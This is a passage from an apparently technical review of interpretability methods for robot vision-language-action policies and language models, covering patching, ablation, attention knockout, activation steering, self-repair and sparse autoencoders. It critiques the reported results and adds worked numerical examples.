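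Grant and colleagues also changed the object named in the instruction but kept the scene the same. They found no significant difference in where the hand ended up in any of three parts of LIBERO, although in the smallest test, with 60 episodes, the name accounted for about 17% of the variation. This seems to conflict with Zhang, Li and colleagues' finding that naming a different object usually redirects π0.5. Comparing average positions can miss such an effect if the same name leads the hand to different places in different scenes.

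### What happens without an instruction

If the policy recognises its task from the scene, it should succeed without an instruction in LIBERO-Object, where the arrangement of objects reveals the target, but not in LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene.

| Model | LIBERO-Object, correct instruction | LIBERO-Object, none | LIBERO-Goal, correct instruction | LIBERO-Goal, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
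| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0.0% | not tested | not tested |

Four models follow the expected pattern. SmolVLA failed all 500 LIBERO-Object episodes without an instruction. In short trials, it succeeded in 11 of 12 with the correct instruction and none of 12 with irrelevant text. But a version of SmolVLA trained on another benchmark, MetaWorld, succeeded in 82% of easy tasks without an instruction and 85% with one. The need for an instruction therefore depends on training as well as on the scene. An empty instruction is also unlike those the models saw in training, so a failure may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from a missing goal.

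When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 episodes. It evidently ignores "do not" but may still use the rest of the sentence. A linear probe on late layers distinguished the kinds of instruction with over 99% accuracy in each of the five VLAs, but this is an easy task because the instructions contain different words.

In another test, the researchers gave π0.5 no instruction but copied in the backbone's states from a run with the correct one. Success rose from 6% to 80% on LIBERO-Goal and from 22% to 70% on LIBERO-Object. They present this as evidence that vision dominates the choice of action. But the backbone processes the instruction as well as the images, so the copied states also supplied the missing instruction. The large gain on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't identify the task, suggests that the instruction information restored the behaviour.

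### Whether the backbone selects the goal

Grant and colleagues argue that the backbone selects what to do and the expert turns that choice into movement. Their first evidence is the difference between SmolVLA's two override rates. Replacing the expert's states sent the arm to the wrong place, and replacing the backbone's states usually made it stall. The misdirected arm fits their account, but the stalling fits it less well, because a backbone state that selects task A's goal should make the robot attempt task A. One would also expect stalling if the replacement had merely disrupted the backbone.

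The second piece of evidence comes from probes that read the goal from π0.5. The paper compares the probes' 76.4% accuracy in the backbone with 62.6% in the expert, but the first figure comes from the backbone's best layer and the second from the expert's last layer.

| Part of π0.5 | First layer | Best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 56.4% | 76.4% (layer 13) | 68.9% |
| Expert | 64.0% | 66.4% (layer 9) | 62.6% |

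In a like-for-like comparison, the backbone leads by 10 points at the best layers and by about 6 at the last layer, while the expert leads at the first. The goal can therefore be read from both parts. For SmolVLA, the researchers instead probed for the state of the robot and scene. Probes on the expert's states recovered 58% of what a reference probe could predict, compared with 13% for probes on the backbone's states.

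Editing the backbone gives much stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then changed the states at the instruction's positions in one layer. They tried copying in the average states from runs with the true instruction, adding each position's average difference in state between the true instruction and the filler, and adding the same direction at every position. An edit succeeded if the robot completed the chosen task.

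| What the model received | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139/150 | 46/50 | 86/90 | 91/100 | 30/30 |
| Filler | 12/150 | 0/50 | 2/90 | 3/100 | 6/30 |
| Filler, states copied | 137/150 | 44/50 | – | – | – |
| Filler, difference added at each position | – | 26/50 | 50/90 | 93/100 | 8/30 |
| Filler, one direction added | 113/150 | 0/150 | – | – | – |
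| Filler, random edit of the same size | 6/150 | 0/150 | 3/90 | 10/100 | 6/30 |
| Filler, edit for another task | 2/150 | 1/150 | 0/90 | 0/100 | 0/30 |

The edit works in four of the five models, and the controls rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect. In π0.5 it worked at layers 2 and 5, after a pilot had found no effect at layers 9 and 13. Copying states at the instruction's positions in such early layers is close to restoring the instruction's words, which makes the task's return unsurprising. The single direction in π0.5 is more informative because it restores the goal without reproducing the separate states of the words. SmolVLA needs a different change at each position, and in X-VLA the edit must also cover the image tokens because the encoder spreads the instruction into them.

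These edits supply a goal where there is none, and the researchers did not test whether the edits can override a competing instruction. The tasks in LIBERO-Goal differ in both the kind of movement and the object, so we can't tell from a restored task whether the edit carries the coarse choice, the fine one or both.

The evidence for the division of labour differs a good deal between models:

| Model | Backbone selects the goal | Expert produces the movement |
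|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | strong, from the single direction | certain at the last layers, but by construction |
| SmolVLA | good, from edits on five tasks, though backbone replacement only stalled the arm | moderate, from the 78.6% override rate |
| GR00T N1.5 | strong, since the edit matched the true instruction | weak, because the override rate depends on the measure |
| X-VLA | moderate, for its separate instruction encoder | not testable, since the paper treats it as a single pathway |
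| OFT | none, since the edit failed | not testable, since it has no separate expert |

These results don't rule out that the expert helps select the goal. Grant and colleagues tested this in π0.5 by exchanging only the 20 of 1,024 dimensions at layer 17 of the expert that best distinguished four tasks. In three of five pairs, the robot still completed its own task every time. The goal information readable in the expert might have no effect on the movement, or the change may have been too small to matter, since exchanging 15 dimensions linked to the movement itself also left the task intact.

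### Removing layers, features and positions

In the same paper, setting any one layer's output to zero reduced success to 0% in X-VLA and in GR00T N1.5's action expert, as did zeroing any of the five layers tested in OFT. Zeroing a layer in SmolVLA's expert lowered average success on LIBERO-Goal only from 74.8% to 71.0%. This smaller drop doesn't show that SmolVLA's layers matter less, because the researchers erased only one feed-forward layer's contribution in that model. In the others they erased the whole residual stream, including everything earlier layers had written to it.

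The researchers also removed features found by sparse autoencoders, one at a time, choosing those that were more active in tasks involving a given concept, such as "open" or "bowl". Success stayed the same in 28% of cases in SmolVLA, 54% in π0.5, 59% in GR00T N1.5, 82% in X-VLA and 92% in OFT. They infer that several features carry each concept, so the rest can make up for the loss, but success would also stay the same if the policy never used the removed feature.

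The experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 were more fragile. At most of their layers, at least 40% of the removals lowered success by 50 percentage points or more. Such a drop need not involve the concept the feature was chosen for. On LIBERO-Object, removing features chosen for a concept left π0.5's success at 93%, while removing features chosen for tracking the arm's movement lowered it by 14 points.

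The timing of a removal also mattered in GR00T N1.5. Across 160 conditions, removing features for the whole episode lowered success by 30.5 percentage points, and removing them only in the early part lowered it by 29.7. Removing them only in the middle or late part lowered it by about 14 points. The features thus seem to make much of their contribution early, when the robot is starting its movement, although an early mistake also has more time to ruin the episode.

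The researchers passed the action tokens' states through a sparse autoencoder, either one token at a time or after averaging over all tokens, and wrote the result back into the policy. Averaging tests whether the tokens need separate states.

| Model | Unaltered | Each token separately | Average of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
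| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

π0.5 and OFT depend on the differences between tokens. Averaging across tokens removes the information that distinguishes the approach, the grasp and the release, even though the autoencoder reproduced the averaged states accurately. The fine choice of where the hand should be at each moment is therefore spread across token positions, and a method that averages over them first would miss it.

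The smaller edit may again explain why averaging had little effect on SmolVLA, since the rest of its residual stream kept the differences between tokens. The results for X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 are hard to interpret. With averaging, X-VLA succeeded 80.4% of the time and GR00T N1.5 82.6% in the main comparison, but only 3.3% and 2.0% in a separate single test of each model that also overwrote the original states. When the researchers instead added only the autoencoder's edit to the original states, success in those tests rose to 100% and 82%. That method preserves the differences between tokens, so the higher success rates show only that a small edit does little harm.

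### Choosing an object by editing the backbone

Work by other groups changes which object a robot picks up without replaying a movement. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, train a linear probe on the backbone of π0.5 to predict a feature of the robot's behaviour, such as which object it will handle. The probe reads the average state over all tokens, $x$, and gives a prediction $\hat\xi = W^\top x + b$. If the prediction is below the desired minimum $\xi_{\min}$, they add

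$$u = (\xi_{\min} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

to every token's state. This is the smallest change that raises the prediction to the minimum. If $W$ has length 2, the prediction is 0.2 and the minimum is 0.8, the change has length 0.3. When the prediction is already in range, the state stays as it is.

They tested this on a physical robot, running each method 50 times on each task. The robot had to choose a banana rather than a metal fork for a blender, a glass bowl rather than a plastic one for an oven, and the handle of a mug of coffee rather than its rim.

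| Method | Banana | Glass bowl | Mug handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered π0.5 | 52% | 48% | 14% |
| Changed instruction | 40% | 62% | 46% |
| Value vectors | 64% | 94% | 38% |
| Edit guided by the probe | 100% | 100% | 74% |

The value vectors come from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), in which Häon, Stocking and colleagues change how a robot moves by raising the activity of feed-forward neurons linked to words such as "fast" or "high". Buurmeijer and colleagues counted an object as chosen if the robot successfully handled it, and did not test whether the robot finished the blender or oven task.

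The probe-guided edit fully controlled which object the robot chose, but did not fully control where it grasped the mug. In simulation, it raised the share of grasps at the base of a wine bottle from 28% to only 73%. The edit might have worked less well on grasps because they are finer choices, but the unaltered policy also strongly preferred the mug's rim and the bottle's top, whereas it chose between the objects about evenly.

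These results are consistent with Grant and colleagues' claim that an edit to the backbone can change the goal, but they don't show that the edited direction represents an object. Buurmeijer and colleagues trained the probes on runs of the unaltered policy in the same tasks and do not report varying the objects' positions. If the banana was always on the left, editing a direction for "go left" would also have produced 50 successes out of 50. Grant and colleagues raise this objection to steering single features in general, because an object and its position occur together in training.

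Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, steer single features of π0.5. According to Grant and colleagues, this steering can change which object a physical robot chooses when it has no instruction. However, most of the features Swann and colleagues found correspond to particular training demonstrations. They classify features by the timing and strength of their activity, such as how many episodes a feature appears in and how long it stays active. Across four backbone layers, they classify 97.4% of features as memorised in a π0.5 trained on LIBERO, which has 40 tasks, and 89.2% in one trained on DROID, which has 1,545.

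A large share of memorised features is consistent with a policy that relies on familiar layouts, and the lower share on DROID suggests that varied training data reduces this reliance. But the classification does not test whether a feature depends on coordinates. A feature that responds to the soup can in any position would still look memorised if the soup can appeared in only a few demonstrations.

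The object-steering studies qualify the claim that VLAs represent coordinates and not objects. The claim holds for the commands at the end of π0.5's expert, as it would for any policy. But the experiments with 13 pairs of household objects found that, earlier in the network, the noun's token carries the identity of the requested object. To test whether a steering direction represents an object or a place, a researcher could fit it with the banana on the left and apply it after swapping the banana and the fork. The direction selects an object if the robot still takes the banana, and a place if it takes the fork.

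## Removing or fixing parts of a network

Replaying a recorded state shows what that state can make a robot do. Ablation tests whether a robot or a language model can still make a choice when a site no longer carries its usual information. The result depends partly on what the researcher replaces that information with.

### What takes the place of the removed part

| Method | What it changes | Artefact it can cause |
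|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | sets a site's output to zero | zero may lie far outside the usual range and act as a strong signal |
| Mean ablation | sets the output to its average over many inputs | the average of "left" and "right" may be a state that never occurs |
| Resample ablation | copies in the output from another, random input | the copy brings that input's choice with it, which may even be the same choice |
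| Attention knockout | stops some tokens from attending to others | attention to the remaining tokens grows, and the information may arrive by another route |

Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a prompt that leads to a tool call and 3 on a matching prompt that leads to text. Setting it to 0 removes the difference between the prompts. But 0 is even further from 5 than 3 is, so later layers may treat both prompts as strong cases for text. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such changes on a common scale. If the neuron's value is $a$ on the prompt and $a'$ on its partner, a replacement value $v$ has the dose

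$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}, \qquad m = \frac{a+a'}{2}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the information about the choice, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value. In the example, zero ablation has a dose of −4 on the first prompt and +4 on the second, so on both prompts the neuron signals "text" four times as strongly as it normally does on the text prompt. Mean ablation has a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 on a single pair. If the neuron's two values are 4.6 and 4.4 and its overall mean is 4, the dose on the first prompt is −5. Gong and colleagues' subtraction of the tool-call vector has an average dose of −1.

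Attention knockout leaves the states alone and changes who can read them. It adds a mask $M$ to the attention scores:

$$\mathrm{Attn} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d} + M\right)V.$$

$Q$ and $K$ are the queries and keys that determine how much one token attends to another, $V$ is the information it collects, and $d$ is the length of a query. $M$ is 0 for permitted pairs of tokens and $-\infty$ for blocked ones. If a token gives three others the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first raises the remaining weights to 0.75 and 0.25, so the token receives two and a half times as much from each of the other two.

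Whether something looks important when removed can depend solely on what replaces it. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) hid the robot's gripper in the camera images given to π0.5. Filling the gripper's outline with the background colour lowered average success on LIBERO by 52.9 percentage points, but filling it with black, which still shows where the gripper is, lowered success by only 6.7 points.

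### Why one failure does not locate a choice

A robot that fails after an ablation may have lost the ability to make the choice under study, or it may have lost the ability to act at all. Grant and colleagues found that zeroing any single layer of X-VLA reduced its success rate to 0%. The robot is unlikely to choose its object separately in every layer, so these failures don't show where it makes that choice.

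To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to score the coarse and fine choices separately. Suppose an intact robot makes the right kind of movement (picking up or pushing) in 95% of episodes and goes for the right object (the soup can or the milk carton) in 95%. Guessing would give 50% for each. A general breakdown would lower both scores. If damage to site X lowers only the movement score, the robot has not broken down, but choosing a movement may simply be the more fragile of the two abilities, so that any damage would affect it first. A second site with the opposite pattern makes that explanation unlikely. Neuropsychologists use the same reasoning about brain injuries and call the pattern a double dissociation. With invented numbers, it looks like this:

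| | Right kind of movement | Right object |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to site X | 55% | 93% |
| Damage to site Y | 94% | 52% |

The table shows that the two choices depend on different sites, but the network may not settle either choice there. Hiding the verb in the instruction and then the noun could produce the same numbers. Patching would be needed to test whether a state at X can also cause a different movement.

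The damage at X and Y should also be comparable. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) introduces suitable controls for an image model. These controls change a block's output by the same amount and at the same positions as the ablation, but in a way unrelated to what the block computed. If such a change at X does as much harm as the ablation, the harm is only weak evidence about the information at X.

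Most robot studies record only whether the robot completed its task. That score cannot reveal a double dissociation, since pushing the right object and picking up the wrong one both count as failures.

### Blocking attention in two robot policies

Shi, Ren and colleagues used attention knockout to compare π0.5 with OpenVLA, an earlier VLA that generates each movement token by token. In one set of tests, they stopped the action tokens from attending to the images, the instruction or the formatting tokens (a start marker and a line break in π0.5). In another, they stopped π0.5's image and instruction tokens from attending to each other while the backbone processed them. The table gives π0.5's success rates over 200 episodes in each of four parts of LIBERO. LIBERO-Spatial tests spatial relations.

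| Attention blocked | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Action tokens to images | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Action tokens to instruction | 86.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Action tokens to formatting tokens | 57.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Action tokens to all text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Between images and instruction | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
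| Between images and instruction, and action tokens to all text | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |

The action tokens clearly depend on the images, while removing their direct access to the instruction lowers success by only 1.3 points on average. Shi, Ren and colleagues conclude that language has a limited role in π0.5. But π0.5's image tokens also carry information from the instruction. In LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene, keeping that information out of the image tokens lowers success to 11.5%, close to the 10% a robot would score by always carrying out the same task. The instruction therefore affects the movement mainly through the image tokens, as Zhang, Li and colleagues also found.

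The LIBERO-10 column shows that a single failure can be misleading. Blocking the exchange between images and instruction lowers success from 93.5% to 0%, but success rises to 71.5% when the action tokens also lose access to the text. The robot can therefore do most of these tasks without the exchange, presumably because it recognises them from the scene. Success probably fell to 0% in the first test because the action tokens were still using text states that the block had made unfamiliar, which disrupted the movement.

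On LIBERO-10, blocking the formatting tokens lowers performance by 36 points, compared with 7.5 for blocking the instruction. Formatting tokens add no meaning to the prompt, but their states can collect information from other tokens. For example, the special token at the end of MolmoAct2's prompt collected the target's location. Blocking formatting tokens also redistributes attention weights, which might explain part of the loss.

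OpenVLA depends on its inputs differently. Its average success rate was 70.5% when intact, 23.4% when the action tokens could not attend to the images, and 0% when they could not attend to the text. Blocking only the line break left it at 70.1%. The drop to 0% may overstate how much OpenVLA depends on the instruction, because the text test also blocked the fixed question that surrounds the instruction in the prompt. The prompt also comes after the images, so its tokens can gather visual information. They evidently do, because OpenVLA still completed 44% of LIBERO-Spatial episodes when its action tokens could not attend to the images directly.

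To find where in the network these connections matter, Shi, Ren and colleagues blocked them in a single layer or in a window of three, five or seven neighbouring layers. They count a connection as spread out if blocking it in every layer does great harm but blocking it in any one window does little. If blocking it in a narrow window does great harm, those layers are a candidate bottleneck. On LIBERO-10, blocking the images around π0.5's most vulnerable layer lowered success to 4%, while blocking the text around any one layer had little effect. In OpenVLA, blocking the text lowered success to 0% at several depths.

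Shi, Ren and colleagues infer that π0.5 has a narrow visual bottleneck and that OpenVLA distributes its information more broadly. The second conclusion needs care because, by their rule, blocking a few layers would do little harm if OpenVLA held spare copies of the information at many depths. But blocking any one of several windows of layers makes OpenVLA fail, which suggests that the model needs all of them, like the inputs to an AND gate, or that the block disrupts the model wherever the researchers apply it. A seven-layer window also covers a larger share of π0.5's action expert (39% of 18 layers) than of OpenVLA (22% of 32 layers).

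### Masking the image one layer at a time

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before Acting*, removed image tokens instead of blocking access to them. They took 1,500 demonstrations from BridgeV2, a collection of robot recordings, and used an object detector to find the robot arm, the object and the area where the two meet. At one layer of the backbone, they set some or all of the tokens for these regions to zero, let the remaining layers run, and measured the error of the predicted movement. They repeated this at other layers in OpenVLA, π0 and their own model.

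In all three models, masking in the early layers raised the error substantially. The effect shrank with depth, and in the deepest layers even removing all the tokens hardly changed the error. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that deep layers make too little use of the relevant parts of the image.

Some of this decline would occur in any transformer. Masking a token affects only later layers, so the number of affected layers falls with depth and reaches zero at the end. The information may also have moved to other tokens by then. In the experiments with pairs of household objects, the target's location appeared in text tokens in the deeper layers, where masking image tokens would not remove it. To test whether the information has moved or is no longer used, a researcher could mask the image tokens at a deep layer, first alone and then together with the text tokens. If the error stays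 low when only the image tokens are masked but rises when both are, the text tokens now carry the information.

Luo and colleagues then fed features from a separate image model into the deeper layers of their own model. The new system outperformed earlier VLAs by 9.0% in simulation and 7.5% on physical robots. This is consistent with deep layers lacking visual detail, but the change also added 0.8 billion parameters and higher-resolution images. The masking test cannot show which choice suffered, because it removed the arm along with the object. A larger error might mean that the model lacked information about what to reach for, or only about where its own gripper was.

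### Holding a state fixed

Fixing a state at a meaningful value allows a more specific prediction than removing it does. The network should keep making one particular choice, which a general breakdown of the network would rarely cause.

An early example is Han, Doya and Tani (2019), in *Self-Organization of Action Hierarchy and Compositionality by Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a recurrent network to drive a simulated two-wheeled robot to a red, a green and a blue target in a set order. The robot could sense the distance and angle of each target but received no signal about which came next, so the network had to remember. It had a low level of 100 neurons, which received the sensor readings and controlled the wheels, and a high level of 50 neurons, which exchanged information only with the low level. The state $u$ of each level changed at its own pace:

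$$u_t = \left(1-\frac{1}{\tau}\right)u_{t-1} + \frac{1}{\tau}\,(\text{new input}).$$

At each step, the low level ($\tau = 2$) kept half of its old state and the high level ($\tau = 8$) kept seven-eighths.

After training, Han, Doya and Tani picked one agent at random and averaged its high-level state at the midpoint of its journeys to each target. When they fixed the high-level state at its average for one target, the agent kept driving to that target, even from new starting positions and with the targets rearranged. When they fixed the low-level state instead, the wheels received one constant command with some noise.

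The first result shows a commitment, because the fixed state determined which target the robot approached while the low level still adjusted the wheels to the layout. The second result follows from the design, because the network computes the wheel command directly from the low-level output. It also doesn't complete a double dissociation, since a robot with constant wheel speeds can't reliably reach any target. Han and colleagues illustrate the effect with example routes from a single agent, so it is unclear how often other trained agents would behave this way.

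They designed this network with a fast and a slow level. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) later looked for goals in a network without such a division, in an agent that had learned to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The researchers identified eleven channels, each a grid of numbers laid out over the maze, that seemed to track the cheese, and edited them to send the agent to other squares. They scored each edit by how likely the agent was to follow the path to the chosen square. In 13×13 mazes, the average score over all reachable squares was 0.647 when they edited a single channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. The choice is finer than in the robot task because an edit can direct the agent to any square, not just one of three targets.

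Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more reliably than any edit. The researchers infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they did not find. The edits could also have been less reliable because the new values only roughly match what the edited channels would hold if the cheese were actually there.

The same channels in a network can represent several goals. In the game Heist, an agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before it can reach a gem. In a maze without locks, where it could have taken any item first, a trained agent still went for the blue key first in 93% of trials. The items produced different levels of activity in shared channels rather than each having a separate channel. Adding the constant 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent take the green key first in 94% of trials. Fixing the activations at zero in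 three arms of the maze made it go to the fourth arm every time. It still avoided the zeroed arms when the items were rearranged, so that intervention controlled which place it went to rather than which item it took. These results come from one small network, and a larger one may represent its goals differently.

### Compensation by the rest of the network

An ablation can also do too little damage, because other parts of the network compensate. GPT-2 small has attention heads that copy the right name to the end of a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". When Wang and colleagues (2022) ablated these heads, other heads, which they named backup name movers, contributed more. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers in the language model Chinchilla 7B and called it the Hydra effect. Ahmad and colleagues discuss both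 as cases of "self-repair".

Suppose a head normally adds 10 to the logit of the marker that opens a tool call. If a researcher removes the head and later layers compensate by adding 7, the logit falls by only 3. The head then looks less important than several others that add 4 each and whose loss later layers don't offset.

The word "backup" suggests parts that wait until something fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that these parts were active all along. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false and found one or two "core" neurons in each that pushed toward the right answer. They then changed the core's dose $\lambda$ and measured how much individual directions in later parts of the network contributed to the right answer. For most directions, the contribution followed a straight line:

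$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

For example, a direction with an own contribution of 1 and $\gamma = -3$ lowers the right answer's score by 2 in the intact model, where $\lambda = 1$. With the core's information removed ($\lambda = 0$), it raises the score by 1. A researcher who only compared the model before and after an ablation would think the direction had started to work differently, in favor of the right answer, although it responds to the core in the same way throughout.

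Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these worked against the core. This high share may be particular to the sample, which included only directions linked to words such as "true" and "false". Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well, which suggests a steady response rather than a switch. In GPT-2 small, the seven heads that followed the same rule all opposed the heads that copy the name.

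The effect can be large for a single neuron. In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron went from lowering the right answer's lead by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9. The whole model's lead was 9.5. But the doses in that test went far beyond the core's usual range, so an ablation near $\lambda = 0$ would have a smaller effect. Giving the core the opposite statement's values cut the lead by 53 to 57%. Giving the whole network those values would reverse the lead, a change of 200%, so the core accounts for 26 to 28% of the full change.

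Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured how much whole layers oppose each other during normal operation. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's contribution to the residual stream tended to point partly against the previous layer's contribution. The cosine similarity between the two averaged about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4. If both contributions are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one added. Removing the first layer also removes this cancellation.

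When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer could write in the missing direction, especially early in the network. They note that this may be a separate mechanism and that such inputs do not occur in normal use. The cancellation is also selective, with some directions almost completely reversed and others strengthened by about half. A probe might therefore detect a choice after one layer even if the next layer mostly removes it.

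Models differ widely in how much damage they repair, so these measurements do not give a single figure for current models, and the compensation of about 70% that Heimersheim and Nanda cite should not be applied to them. GPT-2 has backup heads, yet Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic cancellation between its neighbouring layers. In *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), models that make predictions from tables of data often recovered in later layers after losing one layer, but one of them, TabPFN(2.5), usually did not recover from early damage. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, compensation depended on what the removed block had computed as well as on the size of the change.

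Compensation can also distort a comparison between coarse and fine choices. A site might carry both the movement and the object, while later layers have a backup only for the movement. Damaging the site would then disrupt only the object, so the site would look specific to the fine choice.

Removing two sites separately and then together can reveal whether one backs up the other, because if it does, the joint loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses. The knockouts of π0.5 on LIBERO-10 allow a rough version of this test. Blocking the instruction lowered the success rate by 7.5 points, blocking the formatting tokens lowered it by 36, and blocking both lowered it by 54.5, 11 more than the sum. With 200 episodes per condition, chance could explain an excess of that size, so it is only weak evidence that one group of tokens can stand in for the other.

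## Searching for directions within a layer

Removing or copying a whole layer's state affects everything the state carries. If one layer holds both the kind of action and its target, a researcher can separate the two only by changing the state along some directions but not others. Gong and colleagues used an averaged difference to do this for the tool-call marker. Fine choices can be harder to isolate this way, as a small invented example shows.

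### A large direction and a small one

Suppose a layer's state had only two numbers, and requests for four tools led to these average states:

| Tool | Family | State |
|---|---|---|
| find_weather | look-up | (10, 1) |
| find_flights | look-up | (10, −1) |
| send_email | messages | (−10, 1) |
| send_message | messages | (−10, −1) |

The first number gives the family. The second, which is ten times smaller, gives the member of the family. The steering direction from find_weather to send_email is (−20, 0), and the direction from find_weather to send_message is (−20, −2). Their cosine similarity is

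$$\frac{(-20)(-20) + 0\cdot(-2)}{20\cdot\sqrt{404}} \approx 0.995,$$

so they are less than 6° apart. If a researcher aims at send_email and the direction is off by 3° toward send_message, the state ends up closer to send_message. The change of family would survive an error of almost 60°. Steering with roughly estimated vectors would therefore find the family easily and the member hardly at all. In a real layer, most of an error falls in directions that affect neither choice, so the tolerances are wider, but the family keeps its advantage. The ToolBench results look like this, though shared first tokens would have produced them anyway.

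Comparing two members of the same family removes the problem. Subtracting find_flights from find_weather cancels the family and leaves only the fine direction, (0, 2). Subtracting (0, 2) from send_email also gives send_message, but only because the example is simplified. Real families may not share a fine direction, and their members often have no counterparts in other families.

The small direction is also easy to overlook. The family accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the variation among these four states, so a summary of the layer that keeps only the first number looks almost perfect even though it loses the choice between find_weather and find_flights.

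### Learning which directions to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) tests directions while looking for them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, start from a simple program that could solve the network's task and that contains a variable of interest, such as the tool's family. They run the network on a base input and a source input, then swap part of the state:

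$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + PP^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

The columns of $P$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The new state has the source's values along these directions and the base's values along every direction perpendicular to them. In the four-tool example, if $P$ is (1, 0), the source is a send_message run and the base is a find_weather run, then the new state is (−10, 1), which is send_email.

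The program predicts the answer that should follow if its variable took the source's value. Gradient descent adjusts $P$ so that the network's answers match those predictions as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

The directions need not match single neurons. Geiger and colleagues show this with a network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°, and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. The neurons have the values −0.34 and 0.94 for the inputs (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run gives a sum of 1.54, so the network still answers "false", although changing the first input to 1 should make it answer "true". If the researcher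 rotates the values back before the swap, only the first input is copied and the network answers "true".

They then trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces for "the left pair matches" and "the right pair matches" with an accuracy of up to 100%, while a search over groups of neurons reached 60%. Next they looked inside the left pair's subspace for a smaller one that held the identity of the first object. The best one reached 51%, about chance, so the left pair's subspace encoded whether the objects matched but not what they were.

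The language model BERT gave the opposite result when it had to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". At layer 9, DAS found a subspace for whether the first word implies the second, again with 100% accuracy. But a smaller subspace inside it encoded the identity of one of the words, with 97 to 98% accuracy. The larger subspace therefore recorded the two particular words rather than a single coarse fact about them, and later layers could compute the relation from that record.

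Claims about coarse choices in tool calls need the same check, because a subspace that moves the choice from look-up tools to message tools may only hold the name of one tool. Searching inside it for directions that switch find_weather to find_flights would show whether it does. These accuracies are also the best of three training runs, measured on the training data, so they may be somewhat too high.

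The original method requires the researcher to choose the number of directions in advance. In BERT, the two variables together used up to 512 of the state's 768 dimensions, a space large enough to carry finer information as well. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns the size of each subspace instead.

### Splitting a state into features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which supplied the features for some of the tool-call probes, need no program in advance. They learn to rebuild a state $x$ from its features $z$. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, uses the form

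$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b))\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}^\top z + b.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. Yap's SAEs turn a state of 2,048 numbers into 8,192 or 16,384 features, with at most 64 to 128 of them active. Each feature has its own direction, a row of $W_{\text{dec}}$, so the rebuilt state is a sum of a few directions.

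Gong and colleagues used transcoders, which are similar in form to SAEs but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Transcoder features therefore help to show how a layer turns one state into another, whereas SAE features describe what a state contains.

Training rewards both kinds of network for accurate reconstruction, which favours large directions. In the four-tool example, a single feature for the family would leave an error of only 1%. A researcher can check whether the distinction between tools has been lost by putting the rebuilt state back into the model and counting how often the model still names the right tool and how often it still makes a call.

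### Directions for nested categories

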